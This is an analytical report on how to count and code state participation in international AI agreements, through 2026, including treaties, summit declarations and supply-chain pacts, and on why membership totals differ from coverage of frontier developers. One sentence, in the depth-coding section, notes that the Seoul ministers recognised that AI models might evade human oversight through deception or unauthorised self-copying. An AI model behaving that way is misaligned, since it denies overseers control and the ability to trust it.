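# Measuring Which States Join International AI Agreements, and Whether Membership Matters When Few States Build Frontier AI

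## What international AI agreements are and why anyone counts their members

International AI agreements are the texts and organisations through which states coordinate how they develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They range from summit declarations, which usually create no legal duties, to binding treaties. Most come with a membership count, such as 21 signatories or 38 founding members, and governments and journalists quote these counts as evidence that international control of AI is advancing or stalling.

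International AI agreements take many forms, so this report uses "instrument" for any single international text or body on AI that a state can join. Participation is a state's recorded act of joining an instrument, whether by endorsing, signing, ratifying, adhering or becoming a member. An instrument's breadth is the number of states that have joined it, or their share of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN). Its depth, which a membership count does not measure, is how far it requires members to do something they would not otherwise do.

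### Kinds of instrument

A summit declaration is a statement of shared views that governments agree at a meeting. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union (EU) attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They acknowledged in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and they resolved to cooperate on research into it. They accepted no limits on their own conduct and no inspections.

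Recommendations are a step more formal. An international organisation adopts a set of principles, and states then adhere to them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. By 2024 the recommendation had 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the OECD, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), a survey of the field by a political scientist at Maastricht University.

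The UN General Assembly, which includes all member states, uses resolutions to take common positions or set up bodies. In August 2025, it passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All member states endorsed it, according to UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*. States don't join resolutions individually, so a unanimous one counts as having 193 members as soon as it passes.

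A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding. The main AI treaty is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

States can also found an intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters and members. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

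The last kind is the supply-chain pact, which concerns the inputs to AI more than its uses. Under Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, partner governments pledge to cooperate on secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on.

An instrument's legal force depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, and its title is a poor guide to that. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* classes the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty, whereas the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment expresses aspirations.

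Instruments also differ in who may join. Natorski separates those with open membership from those limited to states in a particular region or alliance, such as the AI guidelines of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A low count for a regional text reflects the limited number of states in the region, while a low count for an open text may mean that states are reluctant to join or that the text is new.

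### How a state joins

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it is willing to continue the process. Where the treaty is subject to ratification, as the Council of Europe's convention is, signing obliges the state only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state then ratifies, consenting to be bound by the treaty's terms. The gap gives the government time to seek approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws it will need. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, a single step with the same legal effect as ratifying. A state may also be able to attach a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions as they apply to it.

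Even ratification may have no immediate effect. Most treaties with many parties have an entry-into-force rule, a condition that must be met before the treaty binds anyone, usually a fixed number of ratifications. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas, for instance, needed 60 and passed that number in September 2025 when Morocco and Sierra Leone ratified it, as AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* reports. Negotiators can also require that certain kinds of state be among those that ratify.

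The AI convention has a rule of this mixed type. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and according to the Council of Europe, at least three of the five must be its own member states. In October 2026, the register in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatures: 20 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, and because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification does not count toward the required three. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. That accurately describes the text, but the convention did not yet bind anyone in October 2026. Once it takes effect, it will bind only those that have ratified it, so if only five have done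 so, the other 16 current signatories will not be bound.

The Shanghai organisation shows the same gap. Countries became founding members by signing its founding agreement, and 38 had done so by November 2026. China became the first of them to ratify it that month, Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A count of completed ratifications that week would therefore have been far lower than the count of members.

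A government joins a non-binding text by endorsing it. It has nothing to ratify, and the text needs no minimum number of ratifications to take effect. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of the countries represented at the summit, not a list of signatures. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024, without any new negotiation.

Binding agreements do not always require more of states than political promises do, since a treaty can commit states to what they already do. Political promises can also lead governments to build something. For example, *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that governments at the 2024 Seoul summit committed to a network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) across ten countries and the EU. Overall, though, Oweke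 considers the follow-through on the summits' declarations and pledges uneven and unclear.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The governments at Bletchley used a slightly wider definition that also includes some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. Under either definition the frontier moves, so a country's companies can reach it or fall behind while the country's treaty commitments stay the same.

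Developing such a system takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on huge amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations in that process. A rough estimate is the number of chips, times the calculations each can do per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve. One widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of top speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

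Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents to compare owners or countries. A stock of chips differs from training compute because a country may use its chips mostly to run finished models, or leave some idle. But chips sit in buildings and draw electricity, so it is at least possible to tell which country they are in. A few countries hold most of them.

States sign the agreements, but companies build nearly all frontier systems. At Bletchley, a smaller group that included both issued a second statement, on testing new models before release. The UK government (2023) listed the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. Eight of the companies were American. The other two were Mistral, which is French, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. China had endorsed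 the main declaration, but neither its government nor any Chinese company was listed in this second group.

Companies rarely become members of international AI agreements. Natorski finds that they and other outside groups are consulted in most AI negotiations, while governments set the agenda, decide the text and remain responsible for carrying it out. In Seoul, companies made a pledge separate from the declarations of leaders and ministers. A state's membership therefore affects a developer only if the government turns its commitment into a requirement the developer must obey.

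How far governments must do this can vary even within one treaty, though each signatory adds one to the count. The Council of Europe's convention obliges each party to address the risks that private companies create, but leaves it some choice about how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which already regulates AI systems on its market. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

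### Two questions behind one number

People who quote a membership count usually have one of two questions in mind, and they do not always make clear which.

One reason to count members is to see who has a say in the rules. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch of the Shanghai organisation that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of the main initiatives it examined. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that many of those governments feel they have spent years trying to correct international tax and debt arrangements that others designed. They want to avoid the same dependence on AI technology and rules that they had no part in making. For them, a long list of members is valuable in itself because it makes the rules more legitimate.

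Membership is only a rough measure of a state's influence over an agreement, however, because states exert most of it while negotiating the text. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration later and was not among the countries that agreed it at Bletchley. Natorski lists Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru among the states outside the Council of Europe that took part in drafting its convention, but none of the five had signed by October 2026, so a count of members omits them.

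The other question, about risk, is whether the rules reach those who could cause the harm. At Bletchley, governments agreed that developers of frontier AI bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. If an agreement is meant to make frontier development safer, the relevant measure is how much of that development takes place under members' jurisdiction. Capability coverage is the share of the world's frontier capability, on a stated measure, that an agreement's members hold.

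A hypothetical world of two countries shows how much the answers can differ. Country A has 10 million people and all the companies that build frontier AI. Country B has 90 million people and no such companies. The two draft an agreement on the safe training of frontier models, and each decides whether to join.

| Who joins | Breadth | People whose government is a member | Capability coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
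| Only B | 1 of 2 states | 90% | 0% |
| Only A | 1 of 2 states | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 2 of 2 states | 100% | 100% |

If only one country joins, the count is one of two, whichever country it is. If only B joins, most people have a government in the agreement, but the rules apply to no frontier developer. If only A joins, the rules apply to every frontier developer, but nine in ten people have no say in them. If B then joins too, breadth doubles and representation becomes complete, but coverage stays the same because the rules already applied to every frontier developer.

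The example is deliberately simplified. Full coverage would achieve nothing if A committed only to what it was already doing. And if the danger is misuse of a finished model, someone in B might cause harm with a system from A, so B's absence could matter.

Real agreements show a milder version of the same split between representation and coverage of risk. The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 attracted more than 60 endorsements, about twice as many as the Bletchley Declaration. China endorsed both, but the United States and the United Kingdom supported the Bletchley text and refused the Paris one. The Paris statement did better on representation, but it is hard to see how it could have covered more of the risk without the United States, which is home to most of the companies in the Bletchley testing group.

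Answering the risk question takes several steps, and their order matters. An analyst first lists the agreements and decides what counts as joining each one, then checks how others made their published counts and indices before relying on the figures. The next step is to measure frontier capability country by country and combine it with membership to see how much of the frontier each agreement covers. The hardest step is deciding which states must join for an agreement to work. That depends on the risk in question, and the theory of treaties and the record of past treaties on the ozone layer and on weapons are both relevant.

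## Building the list: which agreements to include and what counts as joining

A membership count depends on which agreements are included and what counts as joining. The widely quoted UN figure from 2024, that 118 countries were party to none of the main AI initiatives, is based on a list of only seven. A longer list would have given the same figure or a smaller one. An analyst who wants others to be able to check the count therefore writes down the rules first and applies them to every agreement, even when the result looks odd.

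Political scientists have had to solve a similar problem for bodies such as the G7 and G20, which have members but no founding treaty. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan 2022), a dataset article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, maps which states belong to such informal international organisations. The approach suits AI because most of what states have agreed about it is not legally binding. A list built this way includes both binding and non-binding agreements and records the legal form of each.

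The simplest layout has one row for each pair of state and instrument. The columns record the act by which the state joined, the dates of joining and any withdrawal, and the supporting document. Totals are counts of rows, so anyone who disagrees with a counting rule can change it and recount.

### What belongs on the list

A workable rule is to include a text or body if the governments of at least two states agreed to it, its main subject is AI or the inputs to AI, it has a written text, and some record shows which states joined.

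An undated table of AI governance efforts from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) follows a much looser rule. It lists IBM's and Microsoft's in-house principles, a Chinese standard for generative AI and a US executive order alongside the Council of Europe's convention. That makes sense for a survey of everything that shapes AI, but the stricter rule excludes company principles because no state can join them. It also excludes the EU's AI Act, which is binding and applies in 27 countries, because a government can join it only by joining the EU.

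Each text needs its own entry, because one summit can produce several. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced three, which are reproduced in full in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and an annexed statement on safety science. On the second, ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. The number of countries that signed at Seoul is therefore 10 or 27, depending on the text.

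Merging two texts into one entry can also hide a major power's participation. ASPI lists the OECD recommendation and the G20's AI principles as a single entry with 46 participants, of which 38 are OECD members. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's text in June 2019, so the wording is close. China, however, belongs to the G20 but has never adhered to the OECD recommendation. Someone who relied on the merged entry would conclude that China had joined neither.

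Some cases fit the list awkwardly. For General Assembly resolutions, the list records how each was adopted instead of which states joined. Supply-chain pacts are included because they cover AI's inputs, but they may have nothing to do with safety, so they are labeled by subject to avoid inflating the count of safety agreements.

### The act that counts

For each state, the analyst records the strongest formal act it has taken: endorsement, signature, adherence or ratification. Attendance alone does not count, although press reports often fail to distinguish it from these acts.

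Reports on the launch of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, disagree about how many countries signed. Rillera, in *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*, wrote that representatives of eight countries, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, met in Washington in December 2025 to sign its declaration. With the United States, that would make nine. The Lokmat Times, carrying a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, gave seven signatories and named neither the Netherlands nor the Emirates. The smaller figure fits *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which lists the Netherlands among ten partners that joined the following June.

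A statement of support made elsewhere does not count as joining either. Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement, as Tanner and colleagues note, and more than 12 "affiliate" countries took part in the June 2026 summit. Both facts deserve a note in the data, especially Taiwan's endorsement because Taiwan makes so many advanced chips, but neither should be counted as a signature.

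The Bletchley Declaration is a harder case because the countries it lists did not sign it, so requiring signatures would leave the best-known AI declaration with no members. Governments did agree to the text on behalf of those countries, so it is reasonable to count them as having endorsed it.

Votes need a separate column because they express a view without committing a state to anything, and a state can vote differently the next year. In December 2023, 152 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Four voted against and 11 abstained. The United States voted for that resolution but against a successor in 2025.

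### Dates and departures

Most published counts are snapshots, and many are undated. ASPI lists "the US and 53 other governments" for the US-led political declaration on military AI, whereas the US State Department's own list had reached 58 by late November 2024. Both figures were probably right when written. ASPI also counts 46 adherents to the OECD recommendation, while Natorski reports 47 for 2024. The extra adherent comes from outside the OECD, but ASPI neither dates its figure nor names the eight non-members, so a reader cannot tell whether a country joined later or the two sources treat the EU differently.

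The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI shows why departures matter too. The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. The UN also has 193 members, but the two lists differ. The United States, Israel and Liechtenstein were in the UN but outside UNESCO at the time, while Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue were in UNESCO but not UN members. So 190 of the UN's 193 members adopted the recommendation, and the three that did not included the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

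The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. A strict coder would say it never joined the recommendation, because it took no part in the adoption and joining an organisation does not mean accepting everything the organisation adopted earlier. A lenient coder would count it as a member from 2023 until the end of 2026. The strict rule seems better because it requires an act directed at the text itself, but coders have to state which rule they used.

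### The EU and other regional bodies

The EU joins many agreements in its own right, often alongside some of its member states. A membership count can include the EU as zero, one, or 27 members.

The number of participants in the Seoul ministerial statement ranges from 27 to 49, depending on how the EU is counted. The text names 27 states, including five EU members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). Leaving out the EU itself gives 27, and counting it as one more participant gives 28. Treating its endorsement as covering all its member states adds the 22 that are not named, which gives 49.

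The most defensible rule for counting a bloc's members when the bloc joins an agreement depends on whether the agreement is legally binding. When the EU concludes a treaty, EU law binds the member states to it, so the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's convention will have effects in all 27 once the convention is in force. Endorsing a political declaration has no such effect. Ireland was at Bletchley but is missing from the ministers named at Seoul, and it would be odd to credit it with a statement its government either chose not to make or was not invited to make. A main count of named states, with "+ EU" beside it, avoids this problem. The same approach suits the African Union Commission, whose endorsement of the Paris summit statement could not commit the African Union's 55 members.

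### The main instruments to December 2026

The table applies these rules. The figures are for states, except where an entry reads otherwise.

| Instrument | Date | States that joined | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2019 | 47 adherents (2024) | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | 19 + EU | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |
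| UNESCO Recommendation | Nov 2021 | 193 UNESCO members | No | Yes | Non-binding |
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Feb 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Feb 2023 | 58 (Nov 2024) | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 + EU; 29 + EU from Oct 2024 | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Dec 2023 | 152 votes in favour | Voted for | Abstained | Non-binding |
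| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 + EU | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 + EU | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened Sept 2024 | 20 + EU signed; only the EU ratified | Signed | No | Treaty, not in force in Oct 2026 |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Sept 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | 58 to 61, depending on the source | No | Yes | Non-binding |
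| UN resolution on the scientific panel and dialogue | Aug 2025 | 193, by consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Sets up UN bodies |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Dec 2025 | 7 at first; 23 + EU by June 2026 | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| Military AI summit text, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 35 | No | No | Non-binding |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Feb 2026 | 91 states and organisations | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |
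| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 at first; 38 by Nov 2026 | No | Yes | Founding treaty, ratifications under way |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nov 2026 | 6, plus 10 companies | No | No | Non-binding |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | Nov 2026 | 10 | Yes | No | Non-binding |
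| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Nov 2026 | Conference decision | Consensus | Consensus | Opens negotiations |

Apart from decisions that UN bodies take by consensus, only four of these instruments include both the United States and China: the G20 principles, the 2023 call to action on military AI, Bletchley and New Delhi. None of the four creates a legal duty. Since 2024, each country has mostly joined texts that the other stayed out of. The clearest examples are the agreement founding the Shanghai organisation, which China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) dates to 16 July, and the declarations under Pax Silica.

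China has stayed out of the Pax Silica texts, and its government has objected to them. When ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026) lists the ten as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

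The Paris Call of November 2026 is easy to confuse with the Paris summit statement of February 2025 and with a 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity. The 2026 call's signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A press release could truthfully cite 16 signatories, although only six of them are states.

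### The military instruments

Military AI has its own set of texts, partly because agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention do not cover national defence. The United States wrote the political declaration of 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the 2023 summit in The Hague. The United States also endorsed the blueprint at Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that both declined to endorse the text at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and that only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported it.

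A UN arms conference in Geneva, which works by consensus, also discusses autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that in November 2026, after 13 years of talks, the conference's members agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. A coder should enter this as a decision to negotiate, because no state has yet accepted a limit on its weapons through this decision, and far fewer states may eventually sign the result than allowed the talks to begin.

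### An agreement without a text

The hardest case for the inclusion rule also involves the most powerful participants. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026).

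Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He said it covers "any military decisions", but also that it means "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave out most of what AI does in an armed force. The Chinese account differs from both. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI once, reporting Xi's remark that the two countries should communicate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It reports no reply from Trump on this point and does not mention weapons.

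No joint text has appeared to settle which version is right. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Under the rule above, the understanding stays off the list.

The previous summit, in Washington in September, produced slightly more in writing. The White House issued a fact sheet announcing a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet is also one government's description of the agreement. It makes sense to keep both items on a watch list with the date of the last check. The leaders expect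 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could publish something there.

The drawback of leaving the two items off is that a dataset built from texts will miss the military understanding, which, if real, may matter more than a declaration with 60 endorsements. But a dataset that included every agreement an official described on television would soon contain many that one side knew nothing about.

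### Why published counts disagree

Sources give 58, 60 or 61 signatories for the Paris statement of February 2025. Two of the endorsements came from the EU and the African Union Commission, so a count of 60 that includes them falls to 58 without them. The 61 may come from a slightly different version of the list. The gap is mostly a matter of definition, which reports obscure when they call all the signatories "countries".

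The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 grew from 88 to 91 states and organisations as more joined. Some early reports also wrongly stated that the United States and China had not signed. That mistake was much worse than a count that is three short, because leaving out those two countries changes any judgement about whether the declaration reaches the companies that build frontier AI, while an error of three in 91 hardly changes the breadth. It therefore makes sense to check the most important states individually before the total.

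When the official list is not at hand, conflicting membership counts can be checked against other sources, as with Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues give 24 signatories after the June 2026 summit, including the EU. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) has 21 entries and omits Chile, El Salvador and Panama, three of the ten newcomers that Tanner and colleagues name. Adding them gives 24 entries, made up of 23 states and the EU. The list also contains 14 earlier signatories, which is the number left when the ten newcomers are subtracted from 24. Both checks support Tanner and colleagues' figure. Bean's probably counts the EU twice, unless another state signed between the two articles.

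Pax Silica has produced three texts, with 24, 35 and ten signatories. The June statement, with 35, was about promoting AI and was open to a wide group, while the November declaration, with ten, was about protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. No signatory had left, but someone who compared "Pax Silica members" in June and November could report that the coalition had collapsed from 35 to ten.

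Copying mistakes do as much damage as any of this. ASPI's table lists the participants in the UNESCO recommendation as "UN member states" and those in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons as "UNESCO member states and associate members". Somebody appears to have swapped the two cells. For the Council of Europe's convention, the table has no participants, only a message, apparently from spreadsheet software, with instructions to wait a few seconds and try copying again. A program that read this table automatically would import both errors without flagging them.

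A correct total can hide changes in membership. The Seoul ministerial statement had 27 countries, only one fewer than Bletchley six months earlier, but Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped out and Mexico and New Zealand had joined. China was the only serious rival to the United States in building frontier AI.

A coder can avoid most of these errors by working from official records and using the press only to find those records. For a treaty, the best record is the register of the depositary, the office that keeps the official copy and receives ratifications. For a declaration, it is the list that the host government publishes with the text. The US State Department, for instance, published a full list of signatories to the June 2026 statement, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. Governments update such pages without notice, so a coder should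 save a dated copy.

### A code for depth

A membership list does not show what the members agreed to do. Nobody can directly observe an agreement's depth, or how much it changes what governments do, because that depends on what each government would have done anyway. A simple coding scheme can at least separate the kinds of promises members make.

| Code | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shared language: no promise specific enough for an outsider to check | Bletchley, New Delhi |
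| 1 | A named action or standing process, promised voluntarily | Seoul Ministerial Statement, San Francisco Declaration |
| 2 | A legal duty about AI, without independent verification | Council of Europe convention, once in force |
| 3 | A legal duty that someone other than the member can verify | None in AI; elsewhere, the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The coder scores each instrument by its most demanding clause that applies to all members. At Seoul, ministers recognised that a model might evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission, and said they hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit on which capabilities would pose severe risks. The statement scores 1 because, although its wording is soft ("with the ambition of"), anyone could check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed. The San Francisco Declaration also scores 1 because it sets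 up five working groups. The original Pax Silica Declaration scores 0. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text, in which partners affirm a "shared commitment to advance mutual prosperity", and Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, as quoted in Science and Technology Daily, found no implementation mechanism.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement is a treaty, but its legal force does not determine its depth score. China Daily reports that the organization's purposes are to promote cooperation, encourage the orderly development of AI and spread its benefits. The agreement scores 1 for creating a standing body, rather than 2, unless it also contains duties about how members develop or regulate AI.

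The code scores the form of a promise, not its effect, which is an obvious weakness. A treaty that changes nothing scores higher than a voluntary promise that changes something. Coders will also disagree about borderline texts. The governments at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and a coder who regards that as a checkable promise would give the declaration a 1. Having two people score every text separately and publishing the cases where they differ makes such disagreements visible but does not remove them.

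On the stricter reading, Bletchley and New Delhi both score 0 for depth, and New Delhi has about three times as many participants. The later text therefore looks like an improvement on these two measures. But their subjects are very different. The Bletchley text is about catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while the New Delhi declaration avoids the words "risk" and "safety".

A word search is a crude test, since governments can call for "secure" or "trustworthy" AI and mean much the same thing. Still, the omission of both words was probably deliberate, given that the summit series began with AI safety. The omission may also help explain why the list of participants is so long. The United States refused the Paris statement in 2025 and accepted the New Delhi one a year later, and a text without the most disputed vocabulary is easier for every government to sign. If so, the list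 grew partly because governments agreed on less. An analyst interested in frontier risk should record a text's subject as well as its depth, and should not treat New Delhi's 91 participants as 91 supporters of what governments agreed at Bletchley.

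## The existing counts and indices, and how each is made

The figure of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body that the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2023. The count covers all 193 UN members. Several research groups have since published indices that score fewer countries on AI governance, usually treating participation as one of many components. The results are hard to reconcile. For example, the United States belongs to seven instruments and China to two in the UN body's sample, but the United States belongs to seven and China to six on the list behind one Chinese index.

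### How the UN body counted

The advisory body picked seven initiatives from outside the UN system, so it left out the UNESCO Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. It also excluded regional agreements, and it did not count a country as part of an initiative merely because that country belonged to the EU or the African Union.

| Item in the sample | Year | United States | China |
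|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Yes | No |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting group for the Council of Europe convention | 2022–2024 | Yes | No |
| Ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI | 2022 | Yes | No |
| G7 ministers' statement | 2023 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 2024 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **7** | **2** |

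The G7 set up the Global Partnership on AI to put principles for responsible AI into practice. The Council of Europe entry is an odd choice because it counts taking part in drafting the convention instead of joining it, but the convention opened for signature only in the month the advisory body published its report.

The advisory body published the number of states at each score. Multiplying each score by the number of states with that score, then adding the results, gives the total number of memberships.

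| Initiatives joined | States | Memberships |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 | 0 |
| **Total** | **193** | **211** |

The 193 UN members hold 211 memberships in the seven initiatives, a mean of about 1.1 per state. The median is zero. Only the G7 states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to all seven. They make up fewer than 4% of UN members but hold 23% of the memberships.

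Membership differs sharply by region. The advisory body sorted states by UN regional group and found that 48 of the 54 African states belonged to none of the seven, as did 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The figure was one of 23 in Eastern Europe and zero of 29 in the group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States.

Much of Europe's near-perfect record comes from membership in the drafting group. The Council of Europe's members include very small states, such as San Marino and Andorra, that belong to neither the OECD nor the G20 and were not at the summits. Each of these states scores one, while Pakistan, with more than 200 million people, scores zero.

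### How much the result depends on the sample

Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven. Dropping that item leaves six initiatives. The two states that had scored six, apparently Australia and Türkiye, must have joined all of these, so the number of states with a full score rises from seven to nine. The number that joined none stays at 118, because every G7 member also belongs to the other six initiatives.

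Removing a different initiative could raise the number of states with no memberships from 118 to at most 139. A state falls to zero only if the removed initiative was its sole membership, and just 21 states had exactly one. The same limit applies to removing the drafting group, which has the weakest case for inclusion.

Adding one instrument to the sample can change the result completely. All UN members except the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein adopted the UNESCO Recommendation. Those three are in the Western European and other group, where the advisory body found that every state already belonged to at least one instrument. Including the Recommendation would therefore reduce the number of states with no memberships from 118 to zero. It would also raise the mean to about 2.1 of eight (401 memberships across 193 states).

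The size of the zero group also depends on how an analyst treats regional bodies. The African Union has endorsed an AI strategy, and crediting all its members with that strategy would remove the 48 African states from the group, leaving 70 countries. The advisory body's stricter rule therefore produces a higher count.

The figure of 118 is therefore a fairly robust count of states outside the selective groups, but a poor guide to how many states have joined any initiative. The advisory body stated clearly that it had sampled initiatives from outside the UN. People often repeat the number without that qualification, which makes it wrong.

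The seven items also overlap. The G20 took its principles from the OECD text, the Global Partnership grew out of the G7, and the Seoul summit followed on from Bletchley. A government that belongs to the OECD and the G7 gets several points for what is largely one set of relationships. Whether a country scores seven or four therefore depends more on which groups it belongs to than on how committed it is to governing AI.

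### China's score

China scores two, for the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It was not a member of the Global Partnership or the G7, and it had no seat in the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and none of them came from continental East Asia, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

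Iceland also scores two, through the OECD and the drafting group, as does Kenya, through Bletchley and Seoul. The advisory body mentioned that representation was uneven "even of leading AI nations", but its headline numbers give China's absence from five initiatives the same weight as Iceland's. China's score is probably the most important number for a reader who wants to know whether the rules reach the developers of frontier AI, but the reader has to work it out from the membership lists.

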